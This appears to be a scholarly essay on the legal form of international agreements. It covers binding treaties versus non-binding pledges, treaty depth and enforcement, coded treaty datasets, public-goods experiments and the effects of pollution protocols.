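Many agreements don't have the legal form that the usual theories predict. Those theories explain legal form by the problem that states want to solve. A contract puts more of a government's reputation at stake, so it should suit problems where states gain by cheating. A pledge is quicker to negotiate and easier to revise, so it should suit coordination problems and fields that change fast. The Chicago Convention on civil aviation is a contract even though states gain little by secretly departing from shared flying standards. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is also a contract, although governments can hardly punish another state's abuse of its citizens by abusing their own.

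Raustiala thinks domestic politics explains much of the preference for contracts. Groups that want an agreement generally want a binding one. When the 1992 Rio summit produced only non-binding principles on forests, environmentalists attacked them as "hopelessly weak, even a step backward". Groups that oppose an agreement seldom campaign for a pledge, because they would rather have no agreement. Almost nobody therefore prefers a pledge, even though it can be easier for a government to handle domestically. For example, when Raustiala wrote, American law required the executive to report binding agreements to Congress but not pledges.

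Raustiala finds some support in the fact that pledges seem most common in technical areas such as banking supervision, where the groups that demand treaties have little presence. But in a later blog post, *Raustiala on How International Law Works* (2008), he conceded that his explanation may assume too much ignorance among those groups. An environmental organisation with good lawyers ought to know that a binding treaty can lack substance. Christine Chinkin also argued that non-governmental organisations attach little weight to the distinction between contracts and pledges, and Steven Ratner suggested that many officials are unaware of it. If they are right, the political demand for contracts is weaker than Raustiala's explanation requires.

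In his reply, Opinio Juris' *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), Guzman questions whether states use pledges as rarely as Raustiala supposed. Pledges are hard to count because the large collections of international agreements have nearly always focused on contracts. The International Labour Organization alone has sponsored more than two hundred pledges and about as many contracts. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2022), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, built two databases that together hold more than 3,000 non-binding agreements made by the United States. Any general preference for contracts may therefore hold only for large, prominent agreements among many states.

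In Raustiala's account, legality competes with depth and structure. A government that feels obliged to deliver a binding contract still has a say in its contents, so it can make the contract less demanding by asking for less or by weakening the monitoring. This is true however common nonbinding pledges are. Campaigners who insist on a binding text may therefore get a shallower agreement with little or no monitoring.

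Environment ministers might be willing to pledge publicly to cut a pollutant by 30 percent, while their finance ministries expect that a recession or a delayed power station could limit the cut to 20. Missing the target in a non-binding pledge would cause some embarrassment, but missing it in a binding contract would breach international law, so the finance ministries insist that a contract require only 15 percent. The contract is then half as deep as the pledge, though each government is more likely to keep it. Simmons observed the same caution in monetary affairs, where governments hesitate to make legal commitments that they might not be able to honour.

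The same reasoning applies to monitoring. In a passage that Raustiala cites, Dinah Shelton suggests that some non-binding agreements may have stronger monitoring because states will accept scrutiny under them that they would refuse under a binding agreement. For example, a ministry may let foreign experts inspect its records if the worst outcome is a critical report, but refuse if the report could become evidence in a lawsuit.

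States should therefore be able to promise more in a pledge when they want the result but can't be sure of delivering it. Pledges also help when conditions change quickly, as in finance, where a binding text could be out of date before every parliament had ratified it. Regulators who already have similar aims are especially likely to use pledges, which makes it harder to tell whether a pledge's depth comes from its legal form or from those shared aims.

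A sceptic could answer that states promise more in pledges because pledges are easy to make and reveal nothing about what states intend, just as an employer learns nothing from an applicant's claim to be hard-working, because every applicant makes it. Raustiala replies that pledges among many states take too much effort to negotiate, and risk stirring up too much political action, for governments to make them just to avoid looking odd. This is a fair reply to the claim that pledges are easy to make, but a government may also hold a summit for the publicity, so the effort of negotiating doesn't show that it intends to keep its promises.

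### Why states leave out what would make promises credible

Andrew Guzman, then a law professor at Berkeley, derived a similar trade-off without relying on domestic groups. In *The Design of International Agreements* (2003), he asks why states so often make their promises less credible than they could. A state faces greater consequences for breaking a promise if it makes the promise in a treaty, accepts compulsory dispute resolution or agrees to monitoring. Yet states often sign non-binding agreements, and most of their agreements, including treaties, have no mandatory dispute resolution. Since international law has few other means of enforcement, one would expect states to use all three devices whenever they can.

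Guzman's explanation is that international penalties waste value. When a builder breaks a contract with a homeowner, the homeowner receives the damages the builder pays. When a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, but the injured state recovers little or nothing. States could write money damages into their agreements but almost never do, and Guzman does not claim to know why. When they draft an agreement, they have to weigh the breaches a harsher penalty would prevent against the extra loss it would cause when breaches happen anyway.

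In an invented example, country A promises to keep its market open to country B's wheat. This access is worth 10 a year to B. By keeping the promise, A loses 4 in a normal year, 9 in a bad year and 30 in a farm crisis. By breaking it, A loses 5 in reputation if the promise was a pledge and 12 if it was a treaty. A therefore keeps a pledge only in normal years, keeps a treaty in normal and bad years, and breaks either one in a crisis.

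The pledge produces a joint gain of 6 in normal years and a loss of 5 in other years. If 70 percent of years are normal, the average gain is 2.7 a year. The table compares the pledge with two treaties, including one under which A would pay the 12 to B as damages.

| Agreement | Average joint gain with 10% bad years and 20% crises | Average joint gain with 25% bad years and 5% crises |
|---|---|---|
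| Pledge | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Treaty | 1.9 | 3.85 |
| Treaty with damages paid to B | 4.3 | 4.45 |

The two countries do better with the treaty when crises are rare, but with the pledge when crises are common, because the treaty's heavier penalty then falls mostly on breaches it can't prevent. If the penalty is paid as damages, the treaty is better in both cases, because B receives what A pays.

This seems to conflict with the enforcement model of Downs and colleagues, in which deeper commitments need heavier punishment. The models differ in how often punishment occurs. In the tariff model, a punishment severe enough to deter cheating is never carried out, so making it harsher has no downside. Guzman allows for breaches that happen despite the penalty. Deeper commitments are usually more burdensome to keep, so they need stronger deterrence but also lead to more breaches despite it. Which effect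 is larger depends on how unpredictable that burden is, so theory alone doesn't settle whether deep commitments will tend to come in strong or weak legal form.

Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, give another reason for restraint. Studies of contracts between individuals provide some evidence that coercive penalties can make people less willing to cooperate voluntarily. For example, a tenant who would have repaired a fence out of goodwill may do only what the lease requires once the landlord threatens to sue. It is uncertain whether governments react the same way.

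Guzman treats legal form as one of several ways to set how severe the consequences of a breach will be. He assumes, without trying to prove it, that a treaty affects conduct more than an otherwise identical pledge does. His approach also suggests why states almost never attach dispute resolution to pledges, a question he raised in his reply to Raustiala. A state prepared to face a tribunal has already accepted severe consequences for breaking its promise, so it probably has little reason to avoid making the promise legally binding.

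### Where precision belongs

Abbott and colleagues count precision as part of legalization. Raustiala excludes it from legal form and treats weak wording in a binding treaty as a matter of what the treaty requires. He argues that precision is not an advantage in itself, and that its importance depends on who reviews the parties' conduct, especially when an institution is responsible for interpreting a broad standard. When the United States and Britain disputed charges at Heathrow Airport, for instance, arbitrators had to decide what a vague promise to use "best efforts" required.

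A vague treaty clause has a range of possible depths, and an outside interpreter can change which one applies. Suppose a state would discharge 100 tonnes of waste into a shared river without a treaty. One draft treaty requires it to cut this by 20 tonnes, so the highest permitted level, *r*, is 80 and the depth is 20. Another draft requires it to cut its discharges "substantially". If reasonable people could read that as a cut of anything from 5 to 40 tonnes, the depth lies in that range and *r* lies between 60 and 95.

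With no outside interpreter, the state can cut just 5 tonnes. The vague draft is then much shallower in practice, even though its most demanding reading is twice as deep as the precise draft. Now let *q* be the probability that a tribunal will hear a dispute and read "substantially" as 30 tonnes. The expected depth of the vague draft is

5(1 − *q*) + 30*q* = 5 + 25*q*.

The vague draft's expected depth equals the precise draft's 20 tonnes when *q* is 0.6. If the state will not sign a number above 10 tonnes, the vague draft has more expected depth once *q* passes 0.2. Negotiators who insist on a number can therefore lose depth, provided that someone would have interpreted the vaguer word.

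Precision determines how widely interpretations of a duty can vary, while depth depends on where those interpretations lie relative to the baseline. Structure affects who chooses between them. This supports Raustiala's decision to keep precision out of legal form, but simply counting it as substance could hide that the same words can require much more under one review body than under another.

Vagueness can also affect legality. Readers often take loose wording as a sign that the parties did not mean to bind themselves, so a drafter who uses vague terms to make a duty less demanding may also weaken the case that it is legally binding. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, calls form and substance "intimately linked" and credits the insight to recent work by Raustiala, Guzman and others. The link is compatible with Raustiala's separation, because a court could hold that the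 river treaty is binding and still find that a cut of 5 tonnes satisfies it.

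## Depth and legal form across coded treaties

Guzman's model leaves open whether deep commitments tend to come in strong or weak legal form. To find out, researchers have turned large sets of treaties into data by having coders read each treaty and answer a questionnaire about it. The questions cover whether the treaty provides for sanctions, inspections or a tribunal, how precisely it defines what the parties must do, and whether it has an escape clause, which lets a party suspend its obligations in an emergency.

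Coders can answer these questions from a treaty's text, but the text doesn't show what the parties would have done without the treaty. Researchers have therefore measured depth indirectly, either by how much conduct changed after signing or by how many provisions seem demanding.

### Enforcement in fifty environmental agreements

Downs found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement, with depth measured by changes in conduct. He and two colleagues took fifty multilateral agreements from the United Nations Environment Programme's register that were in force and signed by the United States. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Another five used phrases such as "appropriate action", which were too vague to classify. The remaining ten referred explicitly to sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic courts or agencies.

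Downs chose to estimate depth by how much change each agreement had brought about rather than how much it required, because the change brought about related more directly to the actual impact of enforcement. The team compared the status quo at signing with published descriptions of how the agreement had since affected its members' behaviour.

Downs's method measures something closer to effectiveness than to depth. Suppose two treaties with the same baseline each require a 30 percent cut in a pollutant. One imposes fines and achieves the full 30 percent, while the other has no penalties and achieves only 5 percent. The two commitments are equally deep, but Downs's method would score the first as much deeper. The correlation between measured depth and enforcement could therefore arise because enforcement makes treaties work, even if governments ignored depth when deciding how much enforcement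 to include.

Downs thinks instead that governments demand enforcement before they accept deep commitments. Either explanation would count against the managerial school. But governments that already planned to clean up would have had little to fear from a fine, so they might have accepted strong enforcement and then made large cuts that the treaty did not cause. A status quo baseline can't rule this out.

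A correlation of 0.74 means that a straight-line relationship accounts for about 55 percent of the variation in the scores. Most of the fifty agreements had no real enforcement provisions, so the result depends heavily on the ten or fifteen that had some. The correlation also covers only formal provisions, although Downs defines enforcement much more broadly.

Downs would have liked to compare deep agreements that differed only in whether they had enforcement, but states make too few deep agreements without enforcement. He mentions the ambitious but weakly enforced agreements issued under eleven international fisheries commissions, which he says had the compliance problems his theory predicts.

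He also used the depth scores to compare two ways of building an agreement. Fourteen of the fifty began with broad membership, soft commitments and weak enforcement. Seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted others. The median agreement that started small was 53 percent deeper than the median one that started broad, and a significant difference remained after adjusting for size. Membership of the seven also grew by an average of 308 percent. This is some evidence that strong enforcement does not permanently deter states from joining, but the founders of the seven were presumably the keenest states, and might have done more under any rules.

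### Why many treaties have no provision for punishment

A treaty without sanctions can still be well designed. Koremenos, in *The Continent of International Law*, argues that states fit a treaty's provisions to the problem they are trying to solve. Agreements on technical standards, for example, are coordination games and don't need punishments. Pollution treaties are more likely to need them because states are tempted to cheat.

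Koremenos tested this on a random sample from the United Nations Treaty Series, where governments register their agreements. *What's Left Out and Why* (Koremenos 2012) describes it as 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The sample includes agreements between two or more states, but not those between a single state and an international organisation. A random sample is valuable because scholars tend to study famous treaties, which may be unusual.

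About half of the agreements provide for settling disputes, and just over half provide for monitoring. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements provide for settling disputes, compared with about twice that share of the human rights agreements. Formal punishments are less common, and help for parties that struggle to comply is very rare.

| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With formal punishments | With assistance for compliance |
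|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) | 1 (1%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) | 3 (7%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) | 1 (2%) |
| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) | 1 (2%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) | 6 (3%) |

The last column poses a problem for the managerial school, which recommends such assistance. Governments may provide it informally, as Koremenos notes, or they may not expect it to work.

To test whether punishments appear where they are needed, one set of coders recorded the problems each agreement addressed and another recorded its provisions, which made it harder for a coder to infer the problem from the remedy. When states had a strong incentive to cheat, the probability of a formal punishment provision rose by about 30 percentage points on average. It rose by 42 points when governments might later be unable to resist domestic pressure to break a promise they had made sincerely.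 Difficulty in observing what other states were doing had no statistically significant effect.

The model correctly classified about 85 percent of the agreements. Fourteen agreements lacked formal punishments even though the model estimated at least a 50 percent chance that they would have them. Seven of the fourteen concern human rights, including the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

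A provision can be missing because the problem doesn't require it or because something else serves the same purpose. For example, very precise wording may make a tribunal unnecessary. But Koremenos suspects that in some of the fourteen, states deliberately left punishment to an informal understanding. She also cites Simmons's view that human rights treaties work through domestic groups, which use them to pressure their own governments.

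Some of the fourteen may also have required little of many of their members. Koremenos's model doesn't measure depth. It records only whether states had an incentive to cheat, so a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent could receive the same code as one that halves them. On two of the three democracy indices she tried, members of the fourteen differed more from one another than members of the other agreements did. A human rights treaty may require almost nothing new of a liberal democracy and a great deal of a dictatorship, and a single yes-or-no code can't record that difference.

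### Counting provisions in trade agreements

The largest attempt to score depth directly covers preferential trade agreements, in which countries give one another better access to their markets than they give to outsiders. Dür, Baccini and Elsig (2014) introduced the DESTA dataset in *The design of international trade agreements*. They found 733 such agreements signed between 1945 and 2009, and coded the 587 whose full text they could get. Two coders worked independently on each agreement, and a referee resolved their differences. The coders' answers matched closely, scoring above 0.75 for nearly every question on a scale where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

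Dür and colleagues quote the definition of depth from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, but measure it by counting provisions. Their simpler index runs from 0 to 7. An agreement gets one point if it aims to remove all tariffs, with limited exceptions, and another for each of six areas in which it has a substantive provision: services, investment, product standards, government purchasing, competition and intellectual property. For example, a rule that foreign service providers must be treated the same as domestic ones counts, but a statement that the parties want to open their services markets does not.

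A second index uses 48 more detailed items and a statistical model that assumes they all reflect one underlying quality. The model gives rare provisions more weight than common ones, though a provision can be rare without being difficult to carry out. The two indices have a correlation of 0.90, so they rank agreements in much the same way. Neither includes enforcement or escape clauses, so researchers can compare depth with legal form. DESTA now publishes separate indices of depth and flexibility (*Downloads*, 2025).

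Average depth on these indices changed little for about half a century after 1945, then rose considerably. All thirteen agreements with the maximum score of 7 date from 2000 or later. But depth varies a lot within any period. The 1985 agreement between the United States and Israel scores 4, while two that Venezuela signed in 2008, with Paraguay and Uruguay, score 0.

To test whether a count of provisions relates to what countries do, Dür and colleagues compared trade between pairs of countries before and after they signed an agreement, using 536 agreements and data from 179 countries. They adjusted for the size of each economy and for fixed features of each pair, such as distance. Agreements that scored above the median were generally followed by larger increases in trade than those at or below it. Among agreements at least fifteen years old, the deep ones were associated with a long-term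 increase in trade of 106 percent.

This suggests that the index captures something real, but not necessarily how much the agreements changed trade. Trade between countries that signed deep agreements was already higher than the model predicted in the five years before they signed. Dür and colleagues think exporters were preparing for the agreement. If a long-running trend were responsible, trade might also have risen six to fifteen years before signing, but they found no significant rise in that period. They also adjusted for anything that changed in either country in a given year, such as a boom, and deep agreements were still associated with more trade than shallow ones. Even so, increasingly friendly relations between two governments might lead to both more trade and a longer agreement.

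Legal form could also explain part of the difference. In a preliminary paper, Ptashkina (2020) used text mining to score how legally enforceable trade agreements are. Once she accounted for enforceability, the estimated effect of most agreements on trade was considerably smaller.

### Escape clauses in deeper agreements

Governments might insist on a way out before they accept demanding terms. Baccini, Dür and Elsig tested this on the same 587 agreements in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design*. They measured depth by counting the 48 items equally, which produced scores from 0 to 40. They also counted four kinds of escape clause, which let a country suspend tariff cuts when it is short of foreign currency, protect an industry from a surge of imports, impose duties on subsidised goods, or impose duties on goods sold at unfairly low prices.

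Deeper agreements had more escape clauses. Moving from the lowest depth score to the highest raised the probability that an agreement had all four escape clauses by 63 percentage points. It also lengthened the time countries had to phase out tariffs by about eight years.

Deeper agreements had more escape clauses, but the difference was much smaller among democracies. Agreements with a depth score of 10 or less averaged 2.88 escape clauses if every member was a democracy and 1.95 otherwise. For deeper agreements, the averages were 3.57 and 3.64. Baccini and colleagues argue that voters punish politicians for high tariffs but know little about the technical duties that escape clauses allow, so democratic governments want those clauses even in shallow agreements. Other governments can use tariffs until a deep agreement stops them.

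*The Domestic Politics of Institutional Design* finds that escape clauses benefit industries that compete with imports, but not those that depend on exports. Exporters also have reason to worry that foreign governments will abuse the clauses. Accordingly, agreements with more escape clauses also tend to restrict their use, for example by allowing emergency protection only while tariffs are being phased out. This is partly automatic, since an agreement can't restrict a clause it doesn't have, but the relationship held when Baccini and colleagues excluded agreements without any escape clauses.

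The reason depth and escape clauses go together is less clear. The clauses may make governments willing to sign deeper agreements, or deeper agreements may provoke more lobbying for protection. Baccini and colleagues do not test which comes first. Length could also explain both, because a 900-page agreement has room for more provisions of every kind, and their main models of depth and escape clauses do not adjust for it. They acknowledge that governments copy from templates, but argue that the correlation would remain because a template would contain both demanding provisions and escape clauses. But if copying produced the correlation, we could infer little from it about what governments demand in return for depth.

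If the findings from both fields are right, deep agreements tend to have stronger enforcement and more escape clauses. Abbott and colleagues treat escape clauses as weakening obligation, so a deep agreement's legal form can be stronger in enforcement but weaker in obligation.

### Counted provisions and counterfactual depth

Suppose two rich countries already charge each other no tariffs, admit each other's banks and protect each other's patents. They sign an agreement that records these policies and their existing rules on investment, standards, government purchasing and competition. It scores 7 out of 7, though neither country has to change anything. Two poorer countries agree only to cut their tariffs on food from 60 percent to 5 percent. This could transform their farming, but their agreement scores 0 because it doesn't aim to remove all tariffs and covers none of the other six areas.

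In the notation used earlier, let *b*ᵢ be the trade barrier that a country would have in area *i* without the agreement, and *r*ᵢ the highest barrier that the agreement permits. If *w*ᵢ is the importance of each area, the agreement's depth for that country is

*D* = Σ *w*ᵢ max(0, *b*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ).

The simpler DESTA index instead adds one point for each area with a qualifying provision, whatever the difference between *b*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ. It also gives the whole agreement one score, while *D* can differ for each member.

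Even for tariffs, where cuts are numerical, Dür and colleagues had no direct measure of their size. To check whether tariff cuts explained their results, they used the number of years allowed for phasing tariffs out, reasoning that larger cuts take longer. Depth was still associated with more trade after this adjustment, but the phase-out period is only a rough guide to how far tariffs fell.

High agreement between coders doesn't show how much a treaty requires countries to change. Two coders can agree that a treaty contains a clause on patents without knowing whether either country had to change its patent law. Escape clauses make the comparison harder, because a tariff cut that a government can suspend in a bad year constrains it less than one it can't suspend, yet both count the same in the depth index.

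Comparing each treaty's text with current law would not be enough to measure its depth. A trade agreement that only writes down existing practice can still have depth, since some governments sign one to stop their successors from reversing a reform.

Correcting the whole dataset could require up to about 159,000 estimates of what a government would otherwise have done, because the 48-item index would have to be applied to each of the 3,318 initial memberships in the 587 agreements.

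## Laboratory experiments on binding and non-binding pledges

Nobody will ever observe what emissions would have been without the Paris Agreement on climate change, as Barrett and Dannenberg point out in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (2016). In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs and randomly assign players to the same game with or without an agreement. The players without an agreement (the control group) provide an observable baseline.

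### One round of the public-goods game

Most of these experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a project that benefits everyone equally. In the version in Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ten players each contribute between 0 and 100 points. A player who contributes *q* when the group's total is *Q* earns

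10*Q* − *q*².

If everyone contributes 5, the total is 50 and each player earns 475. If everyone contributes 50, each earns 2,500. But if one player drops to 5 while the other nine stay at 50, that player earns 4,525 and the others earn 2,050 each.

Each extra point a player contributes earns her 10 and costs her about 2*q*, where *q* is her contribution. The cost reaches 10 when she contributes 5, so a selfish player contributes 5 whatever the others do. Each extra point earns the whole group 100, so the group does best when everyone contributes 50.

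The depth of a commitment in this game is the contribution it requires minus the baseline contribution. The theoretical baseline is 5 points, but students in the control group contributed 12.3 on average over ten rounds. A rule requiring 10 points would have a depth of 5 measured from the theoretical baseline and none measured from the observed average. Average contributions fell from 15.7 in the first five rounds to 8.9 in the last five, so the same rule would have had a depth of 1.1 in the last five rounds.

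### Pledges that other players grade

Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether reviewing pledges, as the Paris Agreement provides for, makes people contribute more. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 chips worth 10 cents each and 15 worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group 5 cents. Each player would also lose €20 in a disaster, which was certain if the group contributed 50 or fewer of its 100 chips. Each chip above 50 made the disaster 2 percentage points less likely. Contributing a €1 chip beyond the first 50 was worth 45 cents to the player and €2.25 to the group, so each player had a reason to hold back.

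The players first proposed targets for the group, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then pledged a number of chips and contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledges were binding. In three of the four treatments, players also graded each other from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), and everyone saw the average grades. Depending on the treatment, players gave the grades before the contributions, between the two stages or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payoff.

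In every treatment, the average target was higher than the average total pledged, which was higher than the average total contributed. Players without review proposed an average target of 79 chips. Review raised this by about 13 chips when it came before or after the contributions. Pledges were also higher in all three review treatments, though the evidence for this was weaker. Contributions rose most, by 19 percent, when the review came at the end, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time (*p* = 0.112). The other two kinds of review made no clear difference to contributions.

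Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that review is more likely to affect targets and pledges than contributions. This holds for review before contributions, which raised targets by 13 chips but had no clear effect on contributions. But when review came at the end, contributions rose by about 11 chips, from 58 to 69, nearly as much as targets did. The effect on contributions is less certain mainly because they ranged from 25 to 95 chips among the ten groups in that treatment. An experiment this small could easily fail to confirm a real effect of about 11 chips. Even so, 69 chips was far from enough, leaving a 62 percent chance of disaster.

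Pledges predicted contributions mainly when they were low. Players who pledged little almost always gave little, while those who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. The six least successful groups pledged 74.5 chips on average, but none contributed more than 50. When players had only pledges to judge, they gave better grades for higher ones. At the end, when they could compare pledges with contributions, they gave worse grades to those who had pledged more among players who had contributed the same amount.

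*The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments* (2004) reports classroom experiments in which letting players announce their contributions increased cooperation, even though they had an incentive to exaggerate. Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?*, found that pledge and review did not improve cooperation. This experiment tested review, not pledging, because the control group made pledges too. The depth of a non-binding agreement also matters. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements to cooperate fully with agreements to contribute only a minimum. When players could not punish each other, they formed and kept the less demanding agreements more often, as one would expect from the enforcement model of Downs and colleagues.

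### Coalitions that choose their own minimum

Dannenberg and colleagues studied binding rules and varied who set the level. They divided 500 students among five treatments, each with ten groups of ten playing the game described above for ten rounds. The control group had no rule. In two treatments, students could join a coalition whose members had to contribute a fixed amount. Under the full rule, this amount was 5 points multiplied by the number of members, which was best for the members as a group. Under the half rule, it was half that. In the fourth treatment, each coalition member proposed a minimum, and the lowest proposal became binding on all members. The fifth worked the same way, except that all ten players belonged automatically.

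| Rule | Average number of members | Average contribution, all rounds | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 12.3 | 15.7 | 8.9 |
| Full rule | 3.5 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 10.9 |
| Half rule | 3.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| Self-chosen minimum, optional membership | 5.1 | 14.8 | 16.3 | 13.4 |
| Self-chosen minimum, everyone included | 10 | 22.1 | 16.8 | 27.5 |

The averages include players who stayed out of the coalition. In theory, the half rule should have attracted six members instead of three, because it required less of each. It attracted no more members than the full rule, and contributions were lower than with no rule. With about three members, the half rule fixed each member's contribution at about 8 points, well below the 12.3 that students in the control group gave freely. The rule was precise, binding and perfectly enforced, but had no depth for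 the average student. It also barred members from giving more than the fixed amount. Most treaties let parties exceed their obligations, so a shallow treaty probably wouldn't do the same harm.

Self-chosen minimums worked better. When everyone was included, contributions in the last five rounds were about three times those in the control group. But over all ten rounds, there was only weak evidence (significant at the 10 percent level) in tests comparing whole groups that either kind of self-chosen minimum increased contributions.

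When all ten players are included, none has a selfish reason to propose a minimum below 50. A player's proposal matters only if it is the lowest, and then raising it makes everyone contribute more. Some groups reached the ideal level, but in others a few players kept proposing low minimums. These low proposals mattered because 40 percent of contributions were exactly the minimum.

Members of the optional coalitions also chose minimums below the level that was best for them jointly, especially in larger coalitions. Dannenberg and colleagues' regression implies that halfway through the game, a coalition of three would set a minimum of about 12 points, when its joint ideal was 15, and a coalition of five would set about 17, when its joint ideal was 25. A minimum of 12 has little depth compared with the control group's average, though it would still make the least generous players give more.

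In an experiment reported in *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), students were less likely to join a coalition after a round with a stricter minimum contribution. The paper calls this a trade-off between participation and commitment, and it resembles the choice between a broad treaty and a deep one.

### The same minimum with and without binding force

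*Collective minimum contributions to counteract the ratchet effect* (Alt, Gallier and colleagues, 2022) compared binding and non-binding versions of a self-chosen minimum contribution. The 464 participants played in groups of four for five phases of five periods each, and each could contribute up to 100 units per period. A selfish player would contribute 15, while the group would do best if everyone contributed 90.

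Outside the control group, players could not contribute less than they had in the previous period of the same phase. This ratchet rule imitates the Paris Agreement's requirement that each country's new pledge go further than its last. In two treatments, the group also chose a minimum contribution at the start of each phase, again by taking the lowest proposal. The minimum was binding in one of these treatments. In the other, players read in the instructions that they should contribute at least the minimum but could decide for themselves. The table gives average contributions on a scale where 0 is the selfish level and 100 is the ideal.

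| Treatment | All phases | First phase | Last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 38.1 | 46.1 | 31.4 |
| Ratchet only | 24.5 | 34.7 | 19.1 |
| Ratchet and non-binding minimum | 34.4 | 48.6 | 30.3 |
| Ratchet and binding minimum | 49.3 | 41.9 | 54.8 |

The ratchet alone reduced cooperation because players started low to avoid being stuck with a high contribution while others gave little. Adding a binding minimum doubled cooperation, while adding a non-binding one raised it by about 10 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. Cooperation was 15 points higher with the binding minimum than with the non-binding one, but the evidence for this difference was fairly weak (*p* = 0.073), with only forty groups in those two treatments.

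If the experiment had ended after one phase, the non-binding minimum would have looked at least as good as the binding one. Contributions under the non-binding minimum then fell as players saw others contribute less than the minimum and responded by giving less themselves. The binding minimum raised cooperation by only 11 points when compared with the control group instead of the ratchet alone.

Raustiala expects governments to ask for less when an agreement is binding. In this experiment, players chose similar minimums in the first phase, 19 on the scale when the minimum was binding and 22 when it wasn't. By the third phase, the binding minimum had risen to about 40, well above the non-binding one. But these players knew exactly what each contribution would cost them, so they didn't face the uncertainty that, in his account, makes governments cautious.

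Players seem less likely to choose a low level for a binding rule when it also binds others. Under the ratchet alone, a player's first contribution limited only her own later choices, so starting high exposed her to free riders. A common minimum bound the other players too, and after some experience with it, players were willing to set it higher, though still well below the ideal.

### How the public reacts to promises

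Governments may also keep promises because voters would object if they didn't. In *International commitments and domestic opinion*, Tingley and Tomz (2019) asked 2,230 American adults to imagine either that the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 percent, or that it had refused. Respondents then chose between doing nothing and making that cut at a cost of $32 a month per household. Support for the cut was 64 percent without the pledge and 78 percent with it, although everyone had read that the agreement specified no penalties for breaking promises.

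This is a large effect for a non-binding pledge, but the survey probably overstates a pledge's effect in ordinary politics. Respondents read a reminder that doing nothing would violate the pledge, while many voters would never hear about the violation. The survey also compared making a pledge with openly refusing to make one, not with saying nothing.

Tingley and Tomz also found that pledging too little made modest policies seem more legitimate and reduced support for more aggressive ones. A shallow pledge could therefore leave a government under less pressure than no pledge at all. Pledging too much reduced support for ambitious policies that fell short of the target.

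Chaudoin (2012) tested how people react to learning that their leader has broken a trade agreement. Respondents who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little, and the breach clearly influenced only those with no opinion on trade policy. Many voters may care more about what their government does than about whether it keeps a promise.

In *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer asked about 6,000 people in China and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. Support was lower for agreements with weaker legal status and enforcement. But people who prefer a binding agreement won't necessarily punish their government more for breaking one than for breaking a non-binding one. None of these three studies varied whether a broken promise was legally binding, so they don't test Guzman's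 assumption that a treaty affects conduct more than an identical pledge.

### From students to governments

In the games with binding minimums, the software did not let players contribute less than the minimum, whereas governments can break a legally binding treaty. The comparison by Alt and colleagues is therefore better evidence about perfect enforcement than about legality. A binding treaty that nobody enforces might work more like their non-binding minimum.

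The stakes were also small and the sessions short. Students in the coalition experiment earned an average of €10.68 from the game in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. Players in each game had identical payoffs and could see exactly what others contributed, while countries differ in wealth and state their climate pledges in different units.

The three main experiments all recruited students in Magdeburg, and Dannenberg and Sturm each worked on two of them, so their results are not entirely independent. Dannenberg and Martinsson studied members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal, who had long depended on one another. Non-binding agreements had only a weak effect in these groups too, which suggests that the weak effects among students aren't just a result of studying strangers at a university.

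None of the laboratory games included organisations or domestic politics, so a student who pledged 20 chips could hand them over without anyone else's agreement.

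## What pollution agreements changed

In the games, researchers decided at random which players would have an agreement. Governments choose whether to join a treaty, and those that would find it easy are more likely to join. To estimate what a pollution treaty changed, researchers have to compare members with countries that stayed out, and then ask whether the two groups would have behaved differently even without the treaty.

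The most common method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in members' emissions with the change in non-members' emissions. Suppose a treaty allows members 70 percent of their earlier emissions. Members' emissions then fall from 100 to 60, while non-members' fall from 100 to 75. If members would otherwise have followed the same path as non-members, their baseline *b* was 75, so the treaty had a depth of 5 (*b* − *r* = 75 − 70) and an effect of 15 (*b* − *a* = 75 − 60). But if members were replacing coal with gas and would have reached 60 anyway, the treaty had neither depth nor effect, and the method's estimate of 15 would be wrong.

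### A 30 percent cut that every member made

In the 1960s, scientists began to link acid lakes in Scandinavia to sulphur dioxide from the rest of Europe. Governments signed a binding convention on cross-border air pollution in 1979, but it obliged them only to "endeavour to limit" the pollution. The Helsinki Protocol of 1985 required each member to cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30 percent from their 1980 level by 1993. In the scheme of Abbott and colleagues, the protocol ranks high on both obligation and precision.

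Every member met the target of cutting emissions to 30% below 1980 levels by 1993. But in most of Europe, emissions were already falling when talks on the protocol began. Suppose a country emitted 100 units in 1980 and cut this by 3 units a year because it was building nuclear power stations. It would be halfway to the target when it signed in 1985, and would emit 61 units in 1993, below the limit of 70. A second country that expected to emit 80 units in 1993 would have had to cut another 10, so it had a reason to stay out. If only countries like the first one join, every member complies even though the treaty has not reduced emissions. Britain, Spain, Greece, Ireland and Poland were among those that did not join.

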